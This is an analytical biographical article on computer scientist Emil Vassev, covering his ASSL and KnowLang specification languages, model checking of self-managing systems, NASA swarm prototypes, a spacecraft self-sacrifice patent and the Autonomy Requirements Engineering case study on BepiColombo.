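# Emil Vassev: career and work on specifying autonomous systems

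## From Montreal to Limerick: Vassev's career and the problem he worked on

Emil Vassev is a computer scientist who works on machines that manage themselves, especially spacecraft. He studies how engineers can write down what such a machine should do when conditions change, precisely enough for a computer to check it beforehand. He took a master's degree and a doctorate at Concordia University in Montreal. In 2008 he moved to Ireland, where he worked at Lero, the Irish software research centre, first in Dublin and later at the University of Limerick. He wrote much of his later work with Mike Hinchey, who came from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and became Lero's director.

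NASA's ANTS mission, which never went beyond a concept, shows why the question matters. *Developing Autonomic Properties for Distributed Pattern-Recognition Systems with ASSL* (Vassev and Mokhov, 2011) describes it as a swarm of a thousand tiny spacecraft that explore the asteroid belt. A radio signal takes ten minutes or more each way between the belt and Earth, so if one craft hits an asteroid, the others have to notice the loss and deal with it themselves. Engineers must therefore decide how the swarm will respond before launch, and any mistakes they make will go with it. Space agencies have practical reasons to accept this. *On the autonomy requirements for space missions* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2013) names risk and feasibility as major factors in favour of uncrewed craft.

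### Autonomic computing and formal methods

The idea of a self-managing computer system is older than Vassev's research and did not come from space engineering. IBM launched it in 2001 under the name autonomic computing, as an answer to business systems that had grown too complex for people to administer. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which keeps the heart beating without any conscious effort. IBM listed four properties that a self-managing system should have:

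- Self-configuration: a new server joins a network and finds its own settings.
- Self-healing: a network loses one computer and sends that computer's work to a replica.
- Self-optimisation: a web service keeps its response times short while traffic rises and falls, an aim that Inria's *Autonomic systems* sets for a cluster of servers.
- Self-protection: a system detects an intruder and closes the connection.

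There is no settled answer to how much of this a system must do to count as autonomic. Huebscher and McCann (2008) surveyed the field, found the concept poorly defined, and sorted existing systems by how autonomic they were. Operators therefore learn very little from hearing a spacecraft called "autonomic" unless they are also told which faults it will handle and how.

Vassev, Hinchey and Quigley acknowledged in *Towards Model Checking with Java PathFinder for Autonomic Systems* (2009) that the systems that most need to manage themselves are the complex ones, and that their complexity makes the self-managing part hard to design as well. The designer has to foresee situations that an operator would otherwise have handled as they arose. Vassev responded by using formal methods, the branch of software engineering that treats programs and their requirements as mathematical objects.

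A formal specification describes what a system must do in a language with exact rules, so that a computer can analyse the description. For example, in the electric car model in *KnowLang* (Hinchey and Vassev, 2023), the car is in the state "moving" whenever its speed is greater than zero. This formula clearly includes a car crawling through a traffic jam, where people could disagree about whether the English word applies.

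Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system or its specification has a stated property, for example that a traffic-light controller can never show green in both directions at once. Testing the controller for a week would show only that the fault did not occur that week. A proof covers every case the mathematical description allows, but it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out.

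Model checking automates this kind of verification. The engineer supplies a description of the system and a property written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The tool then searches the states the system can reach for a violation. Suppose two programs share a printer and a scanner, and each needs both. A model checker steps through the possible orders of events and finds the one that leads to deadlock, where the first program holds the printer, the second holds the scanner, and each waits forever for the other.

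Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Vassev and colleagues give the example that a message, once sent, eventually arrives. A specification needs both kinds, because a spacecraft that shut down at the first sign of trouble and never restarted would satisfy many safety properties, and only a liveness property would rule it out. A single finite run that ends in a bad state is enough to refute a safety property, but to refute a liveness property, the checker has to find a way for the system to run forever without the good thing happening. In a system with finitely many states, that means finding a loop.

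The method's weakness is how quickly the number of states can grow. If a system consists of *n* processes that run side by side, and each can be in *k* states, the whole system has up to *k*ⁿ combined states. Ten processes with ten states each can give ten billion, and an eleventh multiplies that by ten. This growth is called state explosion, and a swarm of spacecraft, each running several processes, is close to the worst case for it. Vassev and colleagues encountered it in their own specifications, where the number of states grew at least exponentially with the number of concurrent processes.

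### Montreal: GIPSY and the doctorate

Vassev's first research was his master's thesis in computer science, *General architecture for demand migration in the GIPSY demand-driven execution engine* (Vassev, 2005), which dealt with moving pieces of computation between machines. GIPSY, the General Intensional Programming System, is a Concordia project that runs programs written in Lucid and related languages. In these intensional languages, an expression has a value only in a context. For example, "temperature" might have one value for Montreal at noon and another for Dublin at midnight.

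A GIPSY program obtains such a value by issuing a demand, which is a request for a named item in a given context. Pourteymour (2008), in *Implementation and comprehensive study of demand migration systems in Gipsy*, describes how the system generates a demand, passes it on, computes it and stores the result. One demand may trigger others (calculating an average temperature requires all the individual readings), and different computers can work on them at the same time. These computers may be of different kinds and run different software, so the system needs a way to send demands and results between them.

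Vassev's answer was the Demand Migration Framework. According to the publisher's description of *General Architecture for Demand Migration in Distributed Systems* (Vassev, 2010), the framework sets out a general model of communication with persistent messages, which the system keeps until the receiver takes them. Vassev derived a working system from this model to connect GIPSY's machines. Others at Concordia kept building on the design. Amir Pourteymour wrote papers on it with Vassev in 2007 and 2008, and after Vassev had left, Han, Mokhov and Paquet were still unifying the technologies underneath it in *Advances in the Design and Implementation of a Multi-Tier Architecture* (2009).

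Joey Paquet was Vassev's steady collaborator in Montreal. He co-wrote the first nine conference papers listed in dblp's *Emil Vassev*, which date from 2005 to 2007. The 2005 papers are about GIPSY. Two papers from 2006 compare features of programming languages, and a third, co-written with Heng Kuang and Olga Ormandjieva as well, is the first on autonomic computing. In 2007 Vassev and Paquet introduced ASSL, the Autonomic System Specification Language, a notation and toolset for specifying self-managing systems and generating Java code from the specification. That year they and Ormandjieva used it to specify how a system can assess its own reliability while running.

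Vassev completed his doctoral thesis on ASSL, *Towards a Framework for Specification and Code Generation of Autonomic Systems*, in 2008 in Concordia's Department of Computer Science and Software Engineering. He kept some connection to his earlier project, GIPSY. *Intensional Cyberforensics* (2013), a later Concordia thesis, lists GIPSY among the systems for which researchers wrote ASSL specifications. It was an obvious candidate because its many computers have to keep working together when one drops out.

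### Dublin, Limerick and Mike Hinchey

Before moving to Limerick, Vassev joined the Systems Research Group at University College Dublin as a postdoctoral fellow, where he was to work with Aaron Quigley (Quigley 2008, *Nov 2008 Emil Vassev starts as a postdoctoral fellow*). IRCSET, the Irish state's research council for science, engineering and technology, funded the post through a fellowship that Quigley described as highly competitive. Vassev was to give informal seminars in both Dublin and Limerick, and Quigley expected the collaboration with Hinchey to continue.

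Vassev moved from Dublin to Limerick in 2010 or 2011, changing universities but staying within Lero, a research centre with headquarters at the University of Limerick and groups at other Irish universities. The 2009 paper on model checking lists Vassev and Quigley at Lero in Dublin and Hinchey at Lero in Limerick, and papers from 2010 still give Vassev's address as Dublin. By December 2011, Vassev and Mokhov gave his address as Limerick and thanked IRCSET for the Dublin fellowship that had supported part of the work.

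Vassev's partnership with Hinchey began with "Towards an ASSL Specification Model for NASA Swarm-Based Exploration Missions", a paper they published with Paquet in 2008 at a symposium of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. Vassev was then finishing his doctorate in Montreal, and by November of that year Quigley was calling Hinchey the new research director of Lero.

Their earlier publications show what each man brought to the work. Hinchey had written or edited books on formal methods since the mid-1990s. Academia Europaea's *Michael Hinchey* lists them, including a textbook on CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that run at the same time. He also knew the missions, having published "NASA's Swarm Missions: The Challenge of Building Autonomous Software" with three co-authors in 2004. Vassev, Hinchey and Quigley (2009) later cited that paper in *A Self-Adaptive Architecture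 for Autonomic Systems Developed with ASSL*. Vassev had a new language with working tools and needed a demanding system to try it on. A swarm in the asteroid belt suited both of them because it was a real concern of NASA's and nobody could manage it by hand.

The move to Ireland also coincided with a rise in output. By dblp's numbering, Vassev published at least 24 conference papers between 2008 and 2010, compared with about ten in the previous three years.

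### Posts and publications

In January 2014, Muehlhauser interviewed Vassev for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The interview, *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, introduced him as a research fellow at Lero in Limerick. He was then leading Lero's part in the European Union project ASCENS and a joint project with the European Space Agency. The biography lists two books, over 100 peer-reviewed papers and a patent from the work with NASA. Vassev published both books with LAP Lambert, one on ASSL in 2009 and one on demand migration in 2010. They are very probably new versions of his doctoral and master's theses, since the titles are nearly the same.

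A later biography, on the bookseller AbeBooks' page *Emil Vassev*, raises the totals to three books and over 130 papers and gives his post as Senior Research Fellow. It is undated but describes Vassev and Hinchey's *Autonomy Requirements Engineering for Space Missions* (Springer, 2014) as recent, so it probably dates from within a year or two of that book. Both sets of totals come from biographies of the kind researchers usually supply themselves, and neither separates papers that present new results from those that apply the same method to another case.

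Vassev's papers appeared less often from 2016. dblp's *BibTeX records* for Hinchey list two joint papers with Vassev on autonomy requirements in 2016 and two short position papers, in 2017 and 2018, for a conference on vehicle technology. The title of the 2017 paper is a question about whether people can trust autonomous and adaptive systems. *Modeling Self-adaptation* (Vassev, 2018), which he wrote alone for a conference held in Vietnam in November 2017, still lists the University of Limerick as his affiliation. In *The ASSL Approach to Formal Specification of Self-managing Systems*, Vassev and Hinchey (2019) returned to Vassev's doctoral work for a volume in honour of the computer scientist Bernhard Steffen.

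The latest publication that documents a post for Vassev is the 2023 chapter on KnowLang, Vassev's language for giving a self-adaptive system knowledge about itself and its surroundings. Hinchey and Vassev wrote it for another such volume, for the eightieth birthday of the computer scientist Jifeng He, and it lists Vassev at Lero in Limerick with a university e-mail address. The chapter is weaker evidence of new research, because its reference list includes nothing later than 2013 and one of the authors' own papers is still listed as "pending". Hinchey and Vassev name further development of KnowLang's reasoning program as future work. The documented career ends with this chapter, with no job title for 2023 and no indication of whether Vassev has since left Limerick.

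## ASSL and the models of NASA missions

ASSL covers only the part of a system that manages itself. The components that do the ordinary work, such as a camera or a speech-recognition program, are called managed elements and stay outside the specification. The code ASSL generates forms a wrapper that controls them through a small set of functions. The book-length reference for the language is *ASSL* (Vassev, 2009).

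In *ASSL Specification and Code Generation of Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems*, Vassev and Hinchey (2009) name two existing alternatives to ASSL for writing self-management rules. IBM's XML-based policy language lets engineers state when a policy applies, what it should do and how much it matters to the business. R2D2C, a NASA method that Hinchey had helped to develop, derives a formal model from scenarios in restricted English and then generates code. Unlike these, ASSL gives engineers a ready-made structure for self-managing systems. Vassev and Hinchey did not test the three methods on a common task, so their paper does not show which works best.

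### Three tiers

An ASSL specification has three main tiers, which Vassev and Hinchey (2010), in *Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL*, present as three perspectives on one system:

- The AS tier covers the autonomic system as a whole. It holds the system's service-level objectives (targets such as performance), its self-managing policies and its architecture, along with the actions, events and metrics that the policies use.
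- The ASIP tier, short for autonomic system interaction protocol, covers public communication. It defines the messages, the channels that carry them and the functions that send and receive them.
- The AE tier covers each autonomic element, for example one spacecraft. An element has its own objectives, policies, actions, events and metrics. It also has a recovery protocol, a private interaction protocol and a list of "friends", the only other elements that may use the private protocol.

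In ASSL, objectives and metrics are each either true or false. Vassev and Mokhov applied ASSL to an audio-recognition system that runs on several computers, and one of their metrics counts the computers that have failed. The metric is valid only when the count is zero, and the performance objective requires it to be valid, so a single failure degrades the objective and starts the self-healing policy.

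Engineers can leave most tiers empty and must supply only a self-managing policy. The tools reject a specification without one, as Vassev and Hinchey (2011) show in *Developing Model-Checking Mechanisms for ASSL* by disabling the policies in a working example.

### How a policy runs

An ASSL policy uses mappings to connect situations, called fluents, to actions. A fluent is a state that begins with one event and ends with another. In the shortest published example, the event `spaceCraftLost` starts the fluent `inLosingSpacecraft`, the mapping calls the action `notifyEarth`, and the fluent ends when the event `earthNotified` occurs.

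An action can also have guards, which are conditions that must be true before it may run, and an "ensures" clause, which specifies what must be true afterwards. The engineer can specify separately what happens if the action fails.

Vassev and Hinchey published part of a self-protecting policy from one of their ANTS prototypes, in which a spacecraft checks a private message before accepting it. Vassev and Mokhov printed nearly the same policy in full for their audio system, and their listing supplies the missing steps:

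1. Another element sends a private message, which raises the event `privateMessageIsComming` (the authors' spelling).
2. The event starts the fluent `inSecurityCheck`.
3. The mapping calls the action `checkPrivateMessage`, whose guard lets it run only while the fluent holds.
4. The action passes on the sender's digital signature to a function of the managed element, which tests whether the certificate is valid.
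5. The action stores the result in a metric that is true when there is an insecure message. If the test fails, or if an error occurs along the way, the action sets the metric to true.
6. The change in the metric raises an event, either "message secure" or "message insecure", depending on the guards. Either event ends the fluent.
7. The function that receives private messages accepts the message only if the metric is valid, which means false.

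The same listing shows how easily a logical slip can enter a specification. The metric starts at false, and Vassev and Mokhov explain that the closing events occur when its value has changed. If this is taken literally, a first message with a good certificate leaves the metric at false, so neither event occurs and the security check never ends. Whether the generated program would get stuck depends on how the tools implement "changed". The ASSL tools that Vassev finished could not test whether every security check eventually ends, which is a liveness property.

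### From specification to Java

Once a specification passes its checks, the tools translate it into Java. According to Vassev and colleagues, each specified part becomes a class with a single instance, and parts such as events run as parallel threads. Each element also gets a control loop that checks for metrics and objectives that have gone wrong and runs any repair action the engineer has assigned.

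For the self-healing model of ANTS, the generator turned 293 lines of ASSL into 8,159 lines of Java, including comments, in 93 files. Vassev and Hinchey call this ratio, about 28 to 1, an efficiency ratio. The specification is much shorter to read than the program, but the ratio doesn't show how much labour ASSL saves, because a programmer writing the same behaviour by hand might need far fewer lines than the generator produced.

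The generated program is a skeleton that runs but contains some empty methods. Engineers can mark a complicated action as IMPL, and the generator then leaves it for programmers to write. Programmers must also supply the managed elements. In the self-protecting policy, the test of the certificate, on which all the security depends, is therefore ordinary code outside the specification.

A larger gap was that in 2009 the generator could not translate the four ASSL statements for altering a system's structure while it runs: CHANGE, REMOVE, ADD and CREATE. Engineers could write these statements in a specification, and Vassev intended ASSL for systems that alter themselves in this way. Vassev and colleagues proposed giving every element its own code generator and code manager, which would compile the new part, pause the system and swap the part in. They expected this to slow the system down but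 had not yet measured by how much.

### What the tools could check

The consistency checker searches the whole specification for errors such as mismatched types and ambiguous definitions. It also applies built-in rules, including the one that requires a policy. Vassev defined these rules in temporal logic, but the checker has no engine for that logic, so he rewrote them as Java statements and left out operators such as "always" and "eventually". In 2009, Vassev and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, the checker cannot establish safety or liveness properties, the rewriting may have introduced errors, and new rules are hard to add.

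Vassev and Hinchey planned a built-in model checker to fill this gap. They define its task as a triple (*a*, *p*, *g*), where *a* is the ASSL specification of an autonomic system, *p* is the set of correctness properties, and *g* is the state graph that the tool builds from *a*. The properties are written in first-order linear temporal logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the operators about time. If a path through *g* violates *p*, the checker reports it as a counterexample.

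Vassev and Hinchey illustrated the method in 2011 with a liveness property of their Voyager model: if the spacecraft takes a picture, it eventually sends a message to the antennas on Earth. Their argument follows a chain of states in a simplified graph, where an event starts a fluent, the fluent starts an action, the action calls a function and the function sends the message. They worked out the graph by analysis because the search engine did not yet exist, so the example only illustrates how the checker would work.

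The main obstacle was state explosion. In ASSL, every event, fluent and action is a small state machine, and all of them run at once. A spacecraft with one event, one fluent and one action, each either idle or active, has 2³ = 8 states. Ten such craft have 8¹⁰ joint states, about 1.07 billion, and for the thousand craft of ANTS the number has 904 digits. Many of these combinations are unreachable, but real specifications have many more parts. The self-healing model of ANTS started 33 threads with only two craft.

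Vassev, Hinchey and Quigley (2009) proposed two possible remedies at NASA's first symposium on formal methods. One is abstraction, which hides low-level states to make the graph smaller. The other gives each state a probability weight, so that the checker can ignore unlikely states. Weights make the result probabilistic, which suits spacecraft poorly because an untested response does the most damage in rare situations. Abstraction is risky too. In their paper on Java PathFinder, Vassev and colleagues warned that a checker that explores only the paths considered important can miss fatal errors such as deadlocks.

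Two other plans relied on existing model checkers. Vassev and Hinchey worked with Bernhard Steffen and others on translating ASSL specifications into graphs for a tool called GEAR. The other plan used Java PathFinder, developed at NASA's Ames center, which checks the finished program rather than the specification. It runs a Java program through its possible executions, backing up to each point where the program could have taken another course, and reports deadlocks and unhandled errors. Checking the finished program has the advantage of covering any code that programmers add after generation.

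Vassev and his colleagues never reported an experiment with Java PathFinder. They proposed that ASSL insert the choice points automatically, and they described their results as "rather theoretical". They also gave a practical limit of about 10,000 lines of code, which the self-healing model nearly reached with one policy and two spacecraft. In 2011 Vassev and Mokhov wrote as if Java PathFinder were already checking their audio system, but they gave no results. Elsewhere in the paper, they described ASSL's current validation as consistency checking.

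Since model checking could not handle large specifications, Vassev also turned to testing. *Automated test case generation of self-managing policies for NASA prototype missions* (Vassev, Hinchey and Nixon, 2010) describes early work on a tool that traces how a change in an event or action affects a policy. The tool would then generate tests that each follow a single path through that policy.

In 2011, Vassev and Hinchey considered only one of these checking tools, the consistency checker, fully implemented. They had built the data structures for the built-in model checker's state graph, but its search engine, the links to GEAR and Java PathFinder, and the test generator were unfinished. In September 2013 they still described the model checker as under development.

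### The ANTS and Voyager prototypes

Vassev and Hinchey's models of NASA missions were research prototypes that ran as Java programs in simulation. Neither was flight software.

An ANTS team has three kinds of spacecraft. Each worker carries a scientific instrument, a ruler leads the team, and messengers relay signals between craft that cannot reach each other directly. *Swarm Technology at NASA*, a 2012 article by Vassev, Sterritt and colleagues in the magazine *IT Professional*, describes ANTS as a joint concept of NASA's Goddard and Langley centers. One variant would send ten sub-swarms into Saturn's rings. Vassev and his co-authors modelled several ANTS behaviours in ASSL, including self-configuration, self-healing and self-scheduling.

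The self-healing model relies on heartbeats, regular messages that show a craft is still working. The worker sends one every 60 seconds, and the ruler looks for one every 90 seconds. Vassev and Hinchey generated code for one ruler and one worker, ran three versions of it and read the logs.

In the unmodified version, the heartbeats arrived and the ruler confirmed each time that the worker's instrument was sound. For the next run, Vassev and Hinchey added a collision, 75 seconds in, that broke the instrument. The ruler at first reported the instrument as sound because it was relying on a heartbeat sent before the collision. After receiving the worker's damage report, it reorganised the team. Meanwhile, the worker's control loop repeatedly logged that it had no action for correcting the distance to the nearest object.

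The last version moved the collision to 45 seconds, before the first heartbeat, and a guard stopped the worker from sending one. When the ruler checked for the heartbeat, its action failed the "ensures" condition. This failure raised the event for a lost spacecraft, and the system notified Earth.

In all three runs the program behaved as specified, which is good evidence that the generator translated this policy faithfully. The runs are much weaker evidence that the policy would help a real swarm, because Vassev and Hinchey scripted the collisions and rewrote the instrument check so that it reported damage. Their scenario also has a ruler requesting a replacement worker from another ruler, which could not happen because the model had only one ruler. In a June 2021 paper, they again used code generated from the same model to demonstrate self-healing.

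In the 2012 article, Vassev and colleagues accepted that existing verification methods do not scale to a system like ANTS. They argued that ASSL partly overcomes this because developers can generate many prototypes and test them thoroughly. Even thorough testing does not prove that a system is correct.

NASA had launched both Voyager spacecraft in 1977, and their behaviour was known. Vassev and Hinchey (2009), in *Modeling the Image-processing Behavior of the NASA Voyager Mission with ASSL*, modelled how Voyager's pictures reach Earth. Their specification runs to over 1,000 lines and treats Voyager II and the antennas on Earth as autonomic elements. The spacecraft takes a picture, announces the transmission, applies colour filters and sends the pixels. The antennas start and stop receiving in response to messages for each filter, and forward the images to the mission base.

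Vassev and Hinchey (2013) reported to NASA engineers, in workshop slides with the same title, that the generated program's logs showed it strictly followed the policy. They gave no timings or error rates. They noted that the model leaves out most of the spacecraft's components and adds nothing to what Voyager already did. Their longer-term aim was to compare the real mission with more autonomous versions of it, but the self-healing features needed for this were still future work in 2013.

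### The patent on self-sacrifice

The work on swarms also led to US patent 8,275,724, *Method of improving system performance and survivability through changing function* (Hinchey and Vassev, 2012), filed in September 2009 and granted in September 2012. It belongs to the United States, represented by the head of NASA. Under the method, a craft gives up its role or shuts down when that helps the swarm as a whole. Hinchey and Vassev compare this with bees that die when they sting and body cells that destroy themselves.

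The patent lists six triggers: the craft is operating incorrectly, it is likely to jeopardise a primary objective, or it fails to configure, heal, optimise or protect itself.

Under the ASSL policy in the patent, a worker whose instrument stops working first checks whether it can become a ruler or a messenger. If it cannot, it tries to become a shield, which flies near the replacement worker and takes the impact of incoming asteroids. If that also fails, it destroys itself, for example by exploding or steering into the sun, so that other craft do not collide with it. The patent's formal claims mention switching off power, possibly permanently, but not explosions.

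Hinchey and Vassev patented a design that the ASSL tools of the time could not fully produce. To become a shield, a worker removes its old objectives, creates new ones and switches off its other policies. The 2009 generator could not translate the kind of statements this requires. The design leaves the physical transformation as an empty routine for programmers to fill in. It also leaves the decision to each craft, so a faulty self-diagnosis could make a healthy craft shut itself down. The patent includes no tests of how often that might happen.

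Vassev's biographies mention a second patent application as well. It is unclear what became of it.

### Other users of ASSL

Most of the other work with ASSL came from Concordia, where Serguei Mokhov applied it to the audio-recognition system. The system passes recordings through four stages on different computers, and the process stalls if one stage goes offline. Vassev and Mokhov specified a self-healing policy under which the system looks for a replacement when a computer fails. If a computer is only slow, the system tries to repair it first. They also wrote a self-optimising policy under which computers in the final stage share stored results to avoid repeating each other's calculations.

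Vassev and Mokhov concluded that ASSL could express these behaviours for a system that wasn't designed to manage itself. They did not measure whether the system stalled less often or ran faster, and they left full implementation and testing for later. Mokhov's thesis, *Intensional Cyberforensics*, adds the prototype syntax of a "self-forensics" policy for the same system. Mokhov and Steffen's group extended ASSL to new uses, but both published on it with Vassev, so their work isn't an independent test of the language.

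## Autonomy requirements and KnowLang: the European projects

ASSL gave engineers a notation for self-management policies but no method for working out which policies a system needs. Engineers also had to choose in advance which actions a policy would take in each situation. At Lero, Vassev worked on both problems in two European projects. A joint project with the European Space Agency (ESA) produced Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE), a method for finding the requirements. The EU project ASCENS produced KnowLang, a language meant to let a system choose between alternatives while it runs. The ESA project then used KnowLang, and ASCENS used ARE.

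ASCENS stands for Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles. An ensemble is a group of components that forms when a task requires it, such as robots teaming up to reach an accident victim. CORDIS's *Self-Awareness in Autonomic Systems*, the EU's official description, gives the aim as a theoretically well-founded method for building ensembles. The partners were to demonstrate the method on robot swarms, cloud computing and e-mobility (coordinating electric cars with roads, car parks and charging stations).

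The ASCENS project ran from October 2010 to March 2015 under the EU's Seventh Framework Programme, according to Fraunhofer's *Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles*. Martin Wirsing of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich coordinated 17 organisations, including Volkswagen. Vassev led Lero's part, according to his 2014 biography. The project's brochure names him as the contact for ARE and KnowLang, but lists Hinchey among the work package leaders.

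ESTEC, ESA's technical centre, supported the joint project with Lero under a contract, and the work was under way by 2013.

### How ARE works

Requirements engineering means establishing, before a system is built, what it must do. In *Autonomy Requirements Engineering*, Vassev and Hinchey (2013) argue that for a self-adaptive system, engineers must also establish which adaptations are possible, under what constraints, and how the system carries them out. Their method, ARE, does this in four steps.

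Engineers first build a model of the system's goals, using an existing approach called goal-oriented requirements engineering (GORE). In an article for Engineers Ireland, Vassev and Hinchey suggest listing the problems with the current system and its surroundings, then negating each one to get a goal. Engineers can find higher-level goals by asking why a goal matters, and lower-level ones by asking how to achieve it. They record each goal in plain text with its rationale, targets and "actors", which can include an engine, a ground station or the Sun.

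Vassev and Hinchey adapted a checklist called Generic Autonomy Requirements (GAR) to different classes of space mission. Under the checklist, for instance, a satellite that observes the Earth from a low polar orbit should find and keep its own orbit, escape radiation, schedule its own tasks and replan after a failure.

The third step combines the goals with the checklist. For each goal, engineers ask what could threaten it and derive self-* objectives, which are goals a system pursues to manage itself, such as self-protection. These objectives may support the original goal or offer an alternative to it. Finally, the engineers record the result in a formal language. Vassev and Hinchey use KnowLang.

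GAR has nine categories. The examples below come from Vassev and Hinchey's main case study, BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury by ESA and the Japanese space agency JAXA. They all concern the goal of placing the mission's two spacecraft in orbit.

| Category | Meaning | Example from BepiColombo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomicity | The self-* objectives | Protect the craft from strong solar radiation |
| Knowledge | Structured information for reasoning | The planned orbits; how much radiation each instrument tolerates |
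| Awareness | Conclusions from knowledge and monitoring | Whether Mercury's gravity has captured the craft |
| Monitoring | Raw data from sensors and events | The radiation level near Mercury |
| Adaptability | Ability to change behaviour or structure | Adjust the trajectory after a disturbance |
| Dynamicity | Technical means of making a change at runtime | Change communication links |
| Robustness | Ability to cope with errors during operation | Withstand a loss of communication |
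| Resilience | Ability to recover from unforeseen disruption | Withstand changes in the magnetic field |
| Mobility | What moves in the system | Manoeuvres to avoid disturbances of the orbit |

Vassev and Hinchey treat several of these requirements as soft goals, which a system meets to a sufficient degree. For example, a spacecraft can always be a little more robust to lost signals, whereas it either reaches polar orbit or does not. They expect a lower degree for robustness and resilience than for mobility and dynamicity, because a craft cannot manage itself unless it can move and change. Adaptability might even be a "hard" goal, since it determines which parts of the system can change.

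Engineers would set the required degree through probabilities or the conditions in a policy. One example is a soft goal that keeps a craft from taking protective action when radiation is fairly low. Vassev and Hinchey admit that soft goals are hard to specify. Their 2013 paper describes them only in words, not in KnowLang, which leaves a gap in a method whose last step is a formal record.

ARE's main benefit is that it makes engineers go through the same nine categories for every goal. Neither article compares ARE with another method, so it is unknown whether using it leads engineers to miss fewer requirements. Vassev and Hinchey wrote about ARE at greater length in their 2014 book, *Autonomy Requirements Engineering for Space Missions*.

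### BepiColombo: from a goal to a specification

BepiColombo carries two orbiters. ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter (MPO) will study the planet from a low orbit, and JAXA's Mercury Magnetospheric Orbiter (MMO, now named Mio) will study its magnetic field from a more elongated one. In the plan that Vassev and Hinchey used, the orbiters travel to Mercury as one composite module with an electric propulsion module attached. The composite drops the propulsion module on approach and enters a polar orbit. The MPO then separates and descends.

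For this goal of orbit placement, Vassev and Hinchey derived seven self-* objectives with 15 variants:

- Self-jettison (2 variants): release the electric propulsion module at the right moment, and later release the MMO.
- Self-capture (1): work out how to steer so that Mercury's gravity captures the craft.
- Self-escape (1): leave Mercury if necessary.
- Self-low-thrust-trajectory (2): steer the composite module into polar orbit, and the MPO into its own orbit.
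- Self-protection (4): respond to strong solar radiation.
- Self-thermal-control (2): keep equipment and structure within a safe temperature range.
- Self-scheduling (3): decide which task to do next, such as starting an engine.

Self-protection has four variants because two responses are each written once for the composite module and once for the MPO. The craft can either shade or turn off its electronics and instruments, or use its chemical engines to move to a safer position.

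Vassev and Hinchey then switch to the other orbiter, the MMO, for their example in KnowLang. It works as follows:

1. A metric, which represents a sensor, supplies the radiation level outside the craft.
2. If the value is above 50, the craft is in the state `InHighIrradiation`.
3. The situation `HighIrradiation` triggers the policy `MMOProtect_Spacecraft`.
4. If solar radiation is below 90, the policy shades the instruments and turns off electronics.
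5. At 90 or above, the policy has three options: move the craft up, with a probability of 0.5; move it down, with 0.4; or let KnowLang's reasoning program generate the next actions, with 0.1.
6. The craft achieves the goal when it is in polar orbit and no longer in high irradiation.

This shows how ARE turns a mission goal into something a computer can process, but the details are inconsistent. Shading an instrument does not reduce the radiation outside the craft, so between 50 and 90 the policy protects the equipment but cannot achieve its goal. The policy also calls for moving up or down, but Vassev and Hinchey describe the MMO as having no orbit control functions.

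Vassev and Hinchey's description of the chemical engines contains a plainer error. The state "Started" is true if the last action was to stop, and "Stopped" is true if the last action was to start. KnowLang's grammar allows both definitions, so only someone who checks their meaning would notice. They call the specification partial and intend it as a demonstration, which is a better excuse for gaps than for swapped definitions.

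### What happened to the mission

Vassev and Hinchey expected BepiColombo to launch in 2015 and arrive at Mercury in January 2022. It launched on 20 October 2018 and entered orbit on 21 November 2026. Emily B (2026), in *BepiColombo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*, traces 11 months of the delay to an electrical fault in April 2024 that reduced the power available to the ion thrusters.

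The arrival also went partly wrong. BepiColombo began a planned 37-minute burn at 18:24 UTC, but the burn stopped after 77% of the intended change in velocity. The craft then entered safe mode, in which it stops all non-essential activities. Controllers discovered this when contact resumed after a scheduled loss, and by midnight they had confirmed that Mercury had captured the craft. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* attributes the early stop to a software glitch.

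The craft ended up in a stable 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one. Engineers can make up the difference by adjusting the many smaller burns already in the mission plan. ESA still intends to separate the orbiters on 9 December 2026, and Emily B gives April 2027 as the start of the science mission.

The episode is a useful test of the ARE case study because the fault occurred during the operation that Vassev and Hinchey had analysed. Their requirements cover some of the consequences, such as the need to adapt a trajectory after a disturbance, but none of the published requirements for orbit placement mentions a fault in the craft's own software. Replanning after a failure is on the GAR checklist for Earth-observation satellites but not on the list for BepiColombo's orbit placement.

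The real craft also coped more simply than ARE proposes, by shutting down what it did not need and waiting for help from people on Earth. They had time to help because the shortened burn had been enough for capture. A shorter burn might not have left that time, and a craft that could choose its own next step would then have been more useful.

Vassev and Hinchey call the case study a proof of concept and do not claim that ARE influenced the spacecraft. ESA had selected the mission in 2000, long before ARE existed, and the planned launch was only two years away when their paper appeared. Most likely, they used a real mission for an exercise, and ARE had no influence on the mission's software.

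### How KnowLang represents knowledge and makes choices

KnowLang began in the ASCENS project, and Vassev and Hinchey published their first paper on it in 2011. Hinchey and Vassev say in their 2023 chapter that ASSL inspired KnowLang's layered structure. A KnowLang specification is a knowledge base with three parts: the knowledge itself, operators for querying and updating it, and methods of inference.

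Much of the knowledge consists of concepts, arranged in trees from general to specific. In the e-mobility model, for example, "vehicle", "route" and "journey" are concepts, and a particular car is an object belonging to "vehicle". Facts are true statements about these concepts and objects. Rules connect a condition to an action, and constraints can forbid an action.

A concept can have states, each defined by a formula that is true or false. States are the basis for two further structures. A goal is a move into a desired state, sometimes from a specified starting state. A situation combines a state with the actions that led to it and the actions now possible. Policies then connect situations to goals. Hinchey and Vassev define a policy π as

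π = ⟨*g*, *Si*, [*R*], *N*, *A*, map(*N*, *A*, [*Z*])⟩

Here *g* is the goal, *Si* the set of situations that can trigger the policy, *N* a set of conditions and *A* a set of actions. The mapping at the end determines which actions follow from which conditions. The optional items, shown in square brackets, are *R*, the relations between the policy and its situations, and *Z*, the probabilities.

The KnowLang Reasoner, a program that runs inside the autonomous system, uses all this. The system reports new sensor readings, errors and completed actions to it through TELL operators, and requests conclusions or recommended behaviour through ASK operators. Searching a large knowledge base takes time, so engineers can define contexts that hide irrelevant detail. For example, when a robot reasons about where to go, a context can replace its individual wheels with the single concept "motion system".

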